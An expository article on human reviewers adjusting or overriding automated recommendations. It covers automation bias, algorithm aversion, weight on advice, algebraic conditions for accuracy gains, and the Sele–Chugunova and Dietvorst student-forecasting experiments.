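# Human adjustment of automated recommendations that use more information than a person can process

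## What a reviewer of automated recommendations is asked to do

An automated recommendation is a number or a choice that a computer system proposes for a particular case, such as a salary for a new employee, an asking price for an apartment, or release or detention for someone awaiting trial. In many organisations, a reviewer, called the "human monitor" in some of the research, looks at the recommendation before it takes effect and may change it. Reviewers are supposed to correct the recommendation when it is wrong and otherwise leave it unchanged.

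Reviewing an automated recommendation is hard because the system has often combined more information than the reviewer can take in. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) observe in *Humans in the Loop* that algorithms can base decisions on far more factors than a person could consider. The reviewer may then have to correct the result of a calculation that no person could do unaided, perhaps without seeing all its inputs.

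### From a profile to a recommendation

A forecasting task from psychology is a simple example of the reviewer's job. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to estimate how real American high-school seniors had scored on a standardised maths test. Participants gave their estimates as percentiles, where a student at the 60th percentile did better than about 60 percent of test-takers. Participants saw a short profile of each student, and a statistical model could forecast the student's percentile from the same profile.

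Sele and Chugunova (2024), who reused the task in Switzerland for *Putting a human in the loop*, list the nine facts in a student's profile: race, the family's socio-economic status, the occupation the student hopes to have at 30, the highest degree the student expects to earn, region of the country, how many times the student took a preliminary college-entrance test, how many friends are not going to college, favourite subject, and whether the student has taken an Advanced Placement (AP) test, an exam in college-level material. Each fact is a feature, meaning a piece of information about a case that an algorithm uses.

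A statistical model needs past cases to turn features into a recommendation. Dietvorst and colleagues' model drew on data from thousands of seniors whose scores were already known. In the simplest kind of model, a fitting procedure gives each feature a weight and picks the weights that would have produced the smallest errors on those past students. The result is a formula that anyone can apply to a new student. An invented one with only three features might run:

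recommendation = 42 + 4 × (steps above the lowest of five socio-economic groups) + 12 (if the student has taken an AP test) − 3 × (friends not going to college)

The formula gives 42 + 12 + 12 − 6 = 60 for a student in the fourth group, three steps above the first, who has taken an AP test and has two friends not going to college. The weights describe patterns among past students and may not describe causes. If the student dropped those two friends, the formula would give 66, but there would be no reason to expect the student's maths to improve. More elaborate models let one feature change the effect of another, and with hundreds of features the formula becomes too complicated for a person to read.

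Suppose the recommendation is 60 and the student's true percentile is 70. The residual, which is the true outcome minus the recommendation, is then 10. Raising the recommendation to 68 is an adjustment of 8 and cuts the error to 2, while lowering it to 52 increases the error to 18. Every adjustment is in effect a guess at the residual. The reviewer might have good grounds for the guess, such as a teacher's knowledge that the student spent the spring with a tutor. This is private information, which helps predict the outcome and which the reviewer has but the algorithm does not use.

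There is usually plenty of residual to guess at. Dietvorst and colleagues told their participants that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average.

### Who has the last word

Under delegation, the recommendation takes effect without anyone being able to change it, while a human in the loop can change it first. Sele and Chugunova compared the two. For one group of participants, the recommended percentile was automatically submitted as their prediction. The other group saw it pre-filled on the screen and could submit it or type a different number. When the recommendation is a choice instead of a number, replacing it with something else is called an override rather than an adjustment.

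Some arrangements allow only limited changes. Dietvorst and colleagues let some participants who chose the model adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and let others replace 10 of the 20 forecasts outright.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to step in. Being able to step in does not mean a reviewer will, and one who approves everything has delegated the decisions to the system. The EDPS argues that a decision is effectively automated when a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it.

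Organisations also keep reviewers for reasons other than accuracy. Somebody has to answer for the decision, and human review gives the people affected a legal safeguard. It can also make users more willing to accept the system. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles for a human in the loop and stress that not all of them serve accuracy.

### Measuring accuracy

Researchers use three main measures of accuracy, and the choice of measure can determine whether a reviewer looks helpful. Average absolute error is the mean distance between prediction and truth, ignoring direction. Sele and Chugunova use it to score their participants. Average squared error squares each distance before averaging, so one miss of 30 counts as much as nine misses of 10. When the outcome is a choice, such as whether to admit a student to an advanced class, researchers use the share of correct decisions.

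Take four invented students and a school that wants in its advanced class everyone whose true percentile is 60 or higher.

| Student | True percentile | Recommendation | Reviewer's final number | Error before review | Error after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 | 68 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 47 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 2 |
| D | 55 | 65 | 85 | 10 | 30 |

The reviewer has helped if judged by average absolute error, which falls from 10 to 9, but has done harm if judged by average squared error, which rises from 100 to 228. The share of correct decisions stays at three in four, because student D is wrongly placed in the advanced class either way. Squared error suits settings where one large error does more harm than many small ones, and absolute error suits settings where harm grows in proportion to the error.

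The share of correct decisions counts every mistake equally, although Crootof and colleagues point out that mistakes in one direction are often more serious than mistakes in the other. For example, missing a cancer and alarming a healthy patient each count as one error.

### Weight on advice

Accuracy describes the result. A separate measure, weight on advice, describes how far the recommendation moved the person. It comes from experiments in which people first write down their own estimate, then see someone else's, then give a final answer. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, give the formula as

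weight on advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

where A is the first estimate, R the recommendation and B the final answer. A reviewer who first guesses 50, sees a recommendation of 60 and settles on 53 has a weight on advice of (53 − 50) / (60 − 50) = 0.3. Ignoring the recommendation gives 0 and adopting it gives 1.

In practice, people give advice a weight of roughly 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets, most of them about human advisors. People moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. The sensible weight is about 0.5 when the two estimates are independent and equally accurate. People therefore tend to favour their own opinion, which makes their final estimates less accurate.

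Averages of this kind can hide how people respond in individual cases. Someone who ignores the recommendation in seven cases out of ten and adopts it whole in the other three also averages 0.3, without ever compromising. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, general practitioners gave algorithmic advice a mean weight of 0.54, close to an even split between their own judgement and the algorithm's. But more than half of their responses did not fit simple averaging, and in 29 percent they ignored the algorithm altogether.

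Other people do average their own estimate with the recommendation, using the same weights in every case, which is called naive advice weighting. Love and colleagues had 89 participants make many near-identical judgements about the proportions of two colours in a display, enough to study each person separately. The most common pattern was a steady compromise, whether the machine's number was close to the person's own or far from it. Naive advice weighting works reasonably well when the two sources are about equally good in every case, but poorly when the reviewer knows something important about a few cases and nothing special about the rest.

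Weight on advice also requires an estimate made before the recommendation appears. Sele and Chugunova's participants never gave one because the recommended number was already in the box, so their data can be used to calculate the size of each adjustment but not the weight on advice. For choices with no middle ground, such as "admit" or "reject", researchers count how often people switch to the machine's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls this the switch fraction. Neither measure shows whether changing the answer was wise, since someone who fully adopts a terrible recommendation still gets a weight of 1.

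### Following bad recommendations and rejecting good ones

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a reviewer approves the 60 for a student whose profile suggests something higher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. A 2016 review cited in the paper found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. This may be because a reviewer who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row has little reason to read the next one closely.

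The problem persists with newer technology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, though its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. It also seems to vary with the reviewer's background. In a target-identification exercise that Kahn and colleagues ran in 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point showed less automation bias than a comparable sample of the public.

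Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a good recommendation in favour of a worse human judgement. Kahn and colleagues give the example of Iran Air Flight 655, which the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who reported in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. This does not show a general distrust of algorithms, though many later writers took it as proof of one. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, had people guess a man's weight from a photograph and then gave everyone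 the same advice, 163 pounds. The mean weight on advice was 0.45 when people were told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from other people. A 2025 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, summarised by MIT Sloan, partly reconciles these results. It found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment.

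Neither label describes a fixed trait, since the same reviewer can make both errors, accepting bad recommendations and changing good ones. For yes-or-no decisions, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates the two errors by recording what the person thought before seeing the advice. A person who was right but switches to the machine's wrong answer has over-relied on it, while a person who was wrong and rejects the machine's right answer has made the opposite error. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as an ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

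Numerical recommendations fit this scheme badly, since almost every one is somewhat wrong. The natural way to adapt the scheme is to define a good reviewer as one who makes large adjustments where the error is large, small ones where it is small, and all of them in the right direction, which takes more than willingness to intervene or restraint.

### The conjecture about feature-rich systems

The reviewers in the student task could see all the information the model used, which many working reviewers cannot. In the limitations section of their article, Sele and Chugunova write that the number of features in a more sophisticated system "may exceed human capacity". Reviewers might then "have to rely on inferior (or at least limited) information" when deciding on an adjustment. If the system instead displayed all its features as an explanation, reviewers might be overwhelmed. Either way, the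 imbalance between system and reviewer may add to the risk that human intervention makes decisions less accurate.

Sele and Chugunova's experiment did not test this worry, because participants had the same nine features as the model, an amount they say people could process. Participants' adjustments still made the predictions slightly less accurate. That gives the worry some plausibility, but it doesn't show that more features would have reduced accuracy further. In their summary for Oxford Law Blogs, Sele and Chugunova say only that the result is likely to depend on several things, including whether people have access to the algorithm's inputs and can process them.

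The prediction could also be wrong. A reviewer who knows that the system used far more information might adjust less, and so do less damage than a reviewer who has all nine facts and overestimates their own understanding. A short list of facts may also include one that the algorithm never had. In another version of *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may sometimes improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the algorithm lacks.

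The two halves of the conjecture also need different tests. To test the first, researchers would give the algorithm features that the reviewer cannot see, then compare the reviewer's adjustments with those of a reviewer who can see them. The second half concerns information overload, in which people perform worse because they are shown more than they can attend to or combine. To test it, researchers would lengthen the list of features on the reviewer's screen while keeping the recommendation the same.

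## When an adjustment improves accuracy and when it cannot

Whether an adjustment improves accuracy depends on how large it is and how closely it tracks the error in the recommendation. Simple algebra shows how these two factors trade off, so this part of the question doesn't require an experiment.

### The condition for squared error

Call the residual e and the adjustment a. The error is e before the review and e − a after it. Squaring the new error and averaging over many cases, with E[ ] standing for the average, gives

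E[(e − a)²] = E[e²] − 2E[ea] + E[a²]

The first term is the squared error of the recommendation left alone. The average product E[ea] rises with every adjustment in the right direction and falls with every one in the wrong direction. E[a²] is a charge for making changes at all, and the reviewer pays it whichever way the changes go. Adjusting therefore reduces squared error only if

2E[ea] > E[a²]

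The reviewer of the four invented students above made adjustments of 8, −8, −8 and 20 where the residuals were 10, −10, −10 and −10. The average product of adjustment and residual is 10, so the left side is 20, while the average squared adjustment is 148. The adjustments therefore raised the average squared error by the difference, 128, from 100 to 228.

If residuals and adjustments both average zero, E[ea] equals their correlation multiplied by their two standard deviations (sd), and E[a²] equals sd(a)². Dividing through gives the skill a reviewer needs:

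correlation of a with e > sd(a) / (2 sd(e))

Suppose the residuals have a standard deviation of 20 percentiles. A reviewer whose adjustments have a standard deviation of 4 breaks even when the correlation between adjustments and residuals is 0.1. If the adjustments have a standard deviation of 20, the break-even correlation is 0.5. The best standard deviation for the adjustments is the correlation times the standard deviation of the residuals, which is half the break-even value. With a correlation of 0.3, a standard deviation of 6 is best and removes 9 percent of the squared error, while a standard deviation of 12 removes none.

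### What the algorithm has already used

Suppose the algorithm makes the best possible use of its features, so that each recommendation equals the average outcome among all cases with the same features. The residuals within any such group then average zero. (If they averaged 5, the algorithm could have added 5 to the recommendation.) A reviewer who uses only those features makes the same adjustment to every case in the group, so the products of adjustment and residual cancel, E[ea] is zero, and the adjustment increases mean squared error by E[a²]. For example, raising every recommendation in the group by 6 increases its mean squared error by 36. Adjustments that vary with the reviewer's mood don't improve accuracy either, because mood is unrelated to the residual.

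This holds for squared error. If outcomes are skewed, a reviewer could still reduce such an algorithm's average absolute error by moving its predictions from the average outcome towards the median, though a programmer could make the same correction once for all cases.

Otherwise, an adjustment can improve accuracy only by using private information or correcting a flaw in the algorithm. Iakovlev and Liang (2024), in *The Value of Context*, quote the surgeon Atul Gawande's example of private information: a formula may predict well whether a person will go to the cinema next week, but someone who knows that the person has a broken leg will predict better.

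Extra information can only help an ideal reasoner. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) explains why in geometric terms. The best prediction is a projection of the outcome onto the available information, and adding information can only bring the projection closer to the outcome. But this is guaranteed only if the reviewer knows how every piece of information relates to the others and to the outcome.

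A reviewer can have private information and still forecast badly. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) give an example in which the outcome is X plus U plus some noise. The algorithm uses X, and only the expert sees U. The expert notices only whether X and U are positive or negative, and the expert's forecast also contains some noise. The algorithm may then be far more accurate, even though the expert's forecast contains information about U that no algorithm trained on X could supply. Comparing the accuracy of the two would not reveal that information. Alur and colleagues instead pair cases with identical features and swap the expert's decisions within each pair. If the expert has nothing to add beyond the features, the swaps should raise accuracy about as often as they lower it.

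One study examined 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score combines nine facts about such a patient. The doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were correct for 55 percent of patients, while a rule of admitting everyone who scored above 7 would have been correct for 79 percent. Yet the doctors were using information the score lacked. In 1,000 pairs of patients with the same nine facts, swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair would have made the result worse in 42 pairs and better in only 2. The extra information may have included whether the patient takes blood thinners.

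That does not show doctors would improve on the score by overriding it, because they would have to add what they know without losing the information in the score. The later *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers by checking whether their actions predict students' outcomes in ways that administrative records cannot explain.

Iakovlev and Liang compare a human evaluator, who learns a few facts suited to the case, with an algorithm that uses a long fixed list. They assume that nobody knows in advance what the unusual facts mean for the outcome. For someone who wants an accurate evaluation, the algorithm generally becomes the better choice as the number of facts grows. If the person sees 10 percent of the facts and the algorithm sees 90 percent, 14 facts are enough for the algorithm to be better, even when the person's 10 percent is the most favourable selection.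 The result can fail when only a few facts matter or when their meaning is known beforehand, as with the broken leg. It also applies to a choice between two evaluators, whereas a reviewer who starts from the algorithm's recommendation can use both the long list and a fact like the broken leg, provided they combine them properly.

### An illustration with 40 features

In a simple example, an outcome is the sum of 40 independent features, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. The algorithm adds up all 40. The reviewer knows 4 of them and forecasts the sum of those 4. The reviewer then takes a weighted average of the two forecasts, giving their own a weight w of 0.3 and the algorithm's recommendation 0.7.

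Averaging doesn't change the contribution of the 4 features that appear in both the recommendation and the reviewer's own estimate. The other 36 appear only in the recommendation, so averaging shrinks their contribution by 30 percent. The adjustment is therefore −0.3 times the sum of 36 features the reviewer has never seen, and it adds 0.3² × 36 = 3.24 to the squared error.

Now give the reviewer an independent private cue with variance v, which also forms part of the outcome. The recommendation alone misses the cue entirely, so its squared error is v. The reviewer includes the cue in their own forecast, and averaging then lets through 30 percent of it, leaving an error of

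(1 − w)²v + 36w²

This is smaller than v only when v exceeds 36w / (2 − w), which is about 6.4 for w = 0.3. Averaging at that value of w therefore improves accuracy only if the cue matters more than six of the algorithm's features combined. If the reviewer keeps the recommendation and adds the cue's effect to it, the adjustment adds no error and removes all of v.

| Variance of the private cue | Recommendation alone | Averaged at w = 0.3 | Cue added to the recommendation |
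|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.20 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.14 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 13.04 | 0 |

People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3 and their own forecast 0.7, so a weight of 0.3 on one's own forecast is modest. At a weight of 0.7, the added error in this example is 17.64 and the break-even variance is about 19. Experiments can test whether reviewers average in this way, even when they hold private information.

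The example gives some support to the conjecture that feature-rich systems are harder to adjust well. However, the loss in accuracy is w² times the variance contributed by everything the reviewer cannot see, so it does not depend directly on the number of features. If an algorithm used 400 features and the reviewer knew the 4 that account for nearly all of its predictive power, averaging would reduce accuracy very little.

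### Caps and floors

Some reviewers accept most recommendations and change only those that look unreasonable. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses this arrangement mathematically. In its example, software recommends that a filling-station manager charge $5.10 a gallon. The station around the corner charges $4.80, so the manager refuses to go above $5.00. The final price is the lower of the recommendation and the manager's cap.

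A cap that is never below the best price can only help, because whenever it takes effect it moves the price closer to the best one. But the manager doesn't know the best price, and a cap high enough to be safe may rarely take effect. A lower cap will sometimes block a good recommendation. A cap's net benefit is the loss that the blocked recommendations would have caused, minus the loss from charging the cap price instead.

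A human cap on an algorithm's estimate has less room for error as the algorithm gets more data. Suppose the algorithm estimates a quantity by averaging n past observations with variance σ². The cap is certain to help if, when it is too low, its average squared shortfall is no more than σ²/(2n). With a variance of 400, this allows a typical shortfall of about 1.4 after 100 observations and 0.14 after 10,000. A manager's rules of thumb do not improve that quickly, so a human cap usually brings no benefit when the algorithm keeps improving with data.

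Adjustments can help in exceptional cases, where the manager has information the algorithm lacks or the algorithm has a flaw that more data cannot fix. If the algorithm has no access to competitors' prices, matching a cheaper competitor can raise revenue, as long as the competitor hasn't cut its price far below the competitive equilibrium. If the algorithm fits a straight line to demand that follows a curve, the manager can find which of the prices already tried earned the most, and keep the recommendation between the next lower and next higher prices tried.

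An adjustment can also help when past records are wrong. If 5 percent of them overstate the outcome by 40, predictions will be 2 too high however many records there are, and a cap can be set as much as 2 below the highest true value without doing harm. All these results are for idealised managers and simple regression models, and real managers may choose worse caps.

### Overriding a choice between two options

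When there are only two options, an override either corrects a mistake or creates one. Let o be the share of recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and p the share of those overrides on which the algorithm was wrong. Corrections add op to accuracy and new mistakes subtract o(1 − p), so accuracy changes by

o(2p − 1)

If the reviewer overrides 10 percent of recommendations and the algorithm was wrong on 30 percent of those, accuracy falls by 4 percentage points, because out of every 100 cases the reviewer corrects 3 errors and introduces 7. Overrides improve accuracy only when the algorithm was wrong on more than half of the overridden cases.

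A more accurate algorithm is harder to improve by overriding it, because there are fewer mistakes to find among more correct answers. If a reviewer overrides at random, 30 percent of the overridden recommendations will have been wrong when the algorithm is right 70 percent of the time, and 5 percent when it is right 95 percent of the time. To break even, the reviewer must be about 2.3 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one with the first algorithm, and 19 times as likely with the second.

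The measured ability to tell wrong advice from right can be much weaker than that. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), people who disagreed with an AI system rejected its advice in 80 percent of the cases where it was wrong and 66 percent of the cases where it was right. At those rates, rejecting the AI's advice improves accuracy only if the AI is right in fewer than about 55 percent of disagreements. The study also had a second person, who judged independently, break the tie. These tiebreakers caught only 47 percent of the AI's mistakes but confirmed 71 percent of its correct answers, and the final decisions were more accurate because the AI's correct answers were far more common than its mistakes.

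A lie-detection experiment found the same tendency. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people guided by a model that was 90 percent accurate were only 76 percent accurate themselves. By the formula above, they must have departed from the model in at least 14 percent of cases, mostly when it was right. People guided by a weak model were 57 percent accurate, which was also not significantly better than the model alone, so a poor algorithm does not guarantee useful overrides.

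The threshold of one half applies only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If missing a serious illness is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, a doctor who overrides "discharge" does more good than harm on average whenever p is above 10 percent. The emergency doctors also compare better when missed illnesses count for more. They missed about 1 percent of the patients who turned out to need hospital care, while the rule that scored 79 percent would have missed 27 percent.

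High confidence is not enough to justify overriding an algorithm, even when that confidence is well founded. Suppose a reviewer is 95 percent sure in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 950 of them. An algorithm disagrees with the reviewer in 60 cases, including 45 of the 50 in which the reviewer is wrong. The reviewer is therefore right in only 15 of the 60 cases where they could override the algorithm.

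In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider people and algorithms whose stated probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 70 percent happen 70 percent of the time. They prove that any fixed rule for turning two such probabilities into a decision, such as averaging them or siding with the more confident party, does worse in some situations than the less accurate party, unless the rule practically always follows the same party.

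The only safe exception is an override by a calibrated person who is completely certain, and therefore right. That would suit a reviewer whose only job is to catch obvious errors. The theorem rules out guarantees across all possible situations, but adjustments can still improve accuracy in a particular one, where records of past cases can show whether the person or the automated recommendation tends to be right when they disagree.

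Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, treat the combined system's error as a weighted average of the human's error and the algorithm's. If the weights are the same for every kind of case, the combined error must lie between the two. The combined system can be more accurate than both (complementarity) only if the person is better in some cases and gets more weight in those cases.

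### When informative advice makes a decision worse

Receiving a recommendation should never make an ideal reasoner's decisions less accurate, because they could always ignore it. Two models published in 2026 show how a recommendation can reduce accuracy for people who are not ideal reasoners.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping evidence as independent. If a doctor suspects an illness because of a blood test and an algorithm flags the same illness because of the same test, the doctor may take the agreement as confirmation and count the test twice.

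In the model, the person and the AI each draw on some of a common pool of clues. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Precision, the inverse of variance, measures the strength of evidence: τ₀ for what everyone knows at the start, τ_H for the person's clues and τ_A for the AI's. A person who neglects correlation weights each source by its precision, as if no clue appeared twice. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, the expected squared error is

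1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term would be the whole error if the sources were independent, and the second is the error added by their overlap. The person alone would have an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H).

Suppose the person has ten clues and the AI has five, four of which the person already has, and set τ₀ = 1, τ_H = 1 and τ_A = 0.5. Without the AI, the person's error is 0.500. The person could use the AI's estimate to reduce it to 0.493 by allowing for the overlap. If the person neglects the overlap, the error rises to 0.528, so the AI's estimate makes the decision worse even though it draws on one new clue.

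Amin and colleagues show that a person can do worse with the AI than without it when λ is above one half and the AI is weak enough that τ_A is below (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). When λ is below one half, the person always does better with the AI than without it. But for any fixed overlap, a sufficiently strong AI does better alone than with a person who neglects correlation.

A reviewer of a system that uses many features is often in a different position from the person in that example. If the algorithm uses 40 equally informative clues and the reviewer has 4 of the same ones, λ is 0.1. The formula then implies that the reviewer's adjusted recommendation is more accurate than the reviewer's judgment alone, but less accurate than the original recommendation. The recommendation already reflects those 4 clues, so the adjustment counts them twice.

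*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to two-option decisions and lets the person discount the AI's evidence. A person who neglects correlation and gives the AI full weight can be harmed when the overlap λ exceeds one half. At half weight, harm is possible only when λ exceeds three quarters, so some distrust protects against double-counting. In the range where harm is possible, making a weak AI somewhat more capable can lower the person's accuracy further, because the person has more evidence to count twice.

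In the data Kong and colleagues examined, workers mainly trusted the AI too little. The data came from ChatBench, a 2025 dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing an AI model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 61.2 to 82.4 percent. But workers paired with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, reached 85.1 percent, when GPT-4o alone would have scored 88.4. The workers gave the AI's evidence about 0.29 of the ideal weight. They followed GPT-4o in 70 percent of disagreements, and a simulated rule that followed it in 92 percent raised accuracy to 87.7 percent, still slightly below GPT-4o alone. The estimated overlap between the workers' information and GPT-4o's was only about 7 percent, and the data ruled out complete correlation neglect, which would mean treating overlapping evidence as fully independent. The dataset therefore does not support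 the theoretical model's prediction of harm from double-counting.

Advice can also do harm by discouraging people from finding things out, even when they reason correctly. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) describe a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 3 if the patient is severely ill (a 10 percent chance), 1 if at low risk (30 percent) and −3 if the patient has a condition that makes treatment dangerous (60 percent).

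Without AI, the doctor runs some tests, and the resulting decisions have an average value of 0.364. With an AI system that identifies every severe case perfectly, the doctor treats those patients and stops testing the rest, because the remaining benefit no longer justifies the effort. The average value of the decisions falls by 17.6 percent to 0.300, because low-risk patients who would have gained from treatment go without it. The doctor is still better off, because the saved effort outweighs this loss.

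In this model, such a loss can occur only when there are three or more possible states of the world, not just two, such as ill and healthy. In that case, a reviewer who looks for private information only after seeing the recommendation may look for too little of it.

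## Laboratory experiments in which people adjusted recommendations

Sele and Chugunova ran their student-forecasting experiment online in autumn 2021 and published it in 2024. They recruited 292 people with an average age of 24, just over half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university.

### Forecasting students' test scores

Participants forecast the maths percentiles of 20 American students, in four blocks of five. Before each block, they chose whether to receive recommendations from the statistical model or from another person. The human recommendations came from 200 Americans who had done the task earlier. Sele and Chugunova selected recommendations from this group that were within 2 percentiles of the model's for the same student. Participants knew only that each source's recommendations were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

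The researchers randomly assigned 108 participants to delegation and 184 to a human-in-the-loop group, who could change the recommendations as much as they liked. At the end, they drew one of each participant's 20 forecasts at random and paid 15 Swiss francs if it was within 5 percentiles of the student's true score. The bonus fell by 3 francs for every further 5 percentiles of error, down to nothing beyond 25. They gave participants no feedback on their accuracy during the task because users of many real systems don't learn the outcome immediately.

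Delegated forecasts missed by 17.4 percentiles on average, while forecasts in the adjustment group missed by 18.0 (p = 0.04). People in the adjustment group changed 63 percent of the recommendations, by about 11 percentiles on average. The average change across all recommendations, counting unchanged ones as zero, was 6.9 percentiles.

Participants chose the algorithm over the human source 66 percent of the time under delegation, and the right to adjust its numbers raised that share by 7 percentage points. Greater uptake could make up for some bad adjustments in a workplace where the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative, but it could not in this experiment, because the two sources gave almost the same numbers. Participants who could adjust were also more confident in the forecasts they submitted (48 out of 100, against 41 under delegation), although their forecasts were slightly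 worse.

### How much harm the adjustments did

The increase from 17.4 to 18.0 is about 3 percent. If it came entirely from the recommendations that people changed, those became about 1 percentile less accurate on average.

That number can be compared with a rough estimate of the harm from adjusting in random directions. When a recommendation is off by more than the adjustment, a random adjustment does no harm on average, because a right guess reduces the error by as much as a wrong guess increases it. The harm comes from adjusting recommendations that were already closer than that. Suppose the errors in the recommendations were spread evenly between 0 and 35 percentiles, which fits both the average of 17.4 and the fact that a quarter of them were 26 or more. Moving 63 percent of the recommendations by 11 percentiles in random directions would then raise the average error by about 1.1. The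 real adjustments raised it by about half as much, so participants may have guessed the direction slightly better than chance, though the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

Every participant saw the same 20 students, so the statistical test provides some evidence that the loss would recur with other participants, but much less that it would recur with other students.

Within the adjustment group, when the recommendation came from the algorithm, forecasts that people had changed were about 0.6 percentiles more accurate than forecasts that the same people had left alone, a difference well within the range of chance. This doesn't show that the adjustments were harmless, because the changed and unchanged forecasts were for different students, and people left alone slightly more of the recommendations with large errors. The comparison with the delegation group is more reliable, since both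 groups received nearly identical recommendations for the same students.

### Large errors

Sele and Chugunova tested whether participants caught the worst recommendations, those with errors of 26 percentiles or more, which might have excused their changes to good ones. Participants changed 60 percent of the recommendations with these large errors and 64 percent of the others (p = 0.02). The changes they made averaged 9.6 percentiles for large errors and 11.3 for smaller ones. Sele and Chugunova conclude that reviewers failed to serve as an "emergency brake".

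That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because a reviewer may be unable to tell which recommendations have large errors. For example, a student with an unremarkable profile and a recommendation of 50 may score at the 90th percentile because of a gifted teacher, which the reviewer couldn't learn from the nine facts. If the model made good use of those facts, even an excellent reviewer would have no reason to change the recommendations with large errors more often than the rest.

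That would explain equal rates of adjustment, but participants changed the large errors slightly less often. The large errors involved only about five students, a quarter of the 20 profiles. Participants tended to leave alone recommendations in the lowest quarter (below 42) and the highest quarter (above 65.5). If several of the five students had recommendations in those ranges, this tendency alone could have produced the difference.

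The experiment measured how much free adjustment reduced accuracy when the reviewer and the algorithm had the same information, so it can serve as a baseline for comparison with systems that use many more features. It did not test whether people can catch and override serious errors, because it included no planted errors that would be obvious from a student's profile, such as a recommendation of 12 for a student with strong marks throughout.

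### Why people changed so many recommendations

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, gives three reasons people interfere with good advice: they want to feel useful, they underestimate how accurate the system is, and they trust human judgement more than a machine's.

The third reason explains little in the student experiment. Participants changed human recommendations as often as algorithmic ones, and they reported more confidence in the algorithm (57 out of 100) than in the human source (46). When they made a change, they moved the algorithm's numbers about 0.9 percentiles less than the human's. The wish to contribute fits these results better, and earlier experiments with the same task give that explanation some support.

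### The same task with limits on adjustment

In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues published three experiments that used the student task. In the first, 288 people in a university laboratory chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or their own. When they could not change its forecasts, 32 percent chose the model. The share was 76 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 percent when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts.

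The second experiment, with 816 online workers, varied how far people could move the model's forecasts. When they could not change the forecasts, 47 percent chose to use the model. That share was 71 percent when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles or up to 5, and 68 percent when the limit was 2. Participants with a limit of 10 moved forecasts by only 5.0 percentiles on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3. People seem to have wanted some control over the forecasts, without caring much how much control they had.

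In Dietvorst and colleagues' first two experiments, people who could adjust the model made more accurate forecasts than people who could not. Sele and Chugunova's Swiss experiment appears to show the opposite, but its comparison group was different. Most people who could not adjust the model in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had turned it down and relied on their own, much worse forecasts, while those in the Swiss experiment had to submit a recommendation as it stood. Free adjustment was therefore more accurate than unaided judgement but less accurate than submitting recommendations unchanged.

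In their third experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues directly compared adjustment with delegation. They randomly assigned 818 online workers to one of three methods for their first ten forecasts. One group had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, another could move them by up to 10 percentiles, and the last could change them freely. The group that could change them freely made significantly larger errors than the model-only group (p = 0.021). The group limited to 10 percentiles did about as well as the model-only group (p = 0.531). The difference between limited and free adjustment was not significant in this round.

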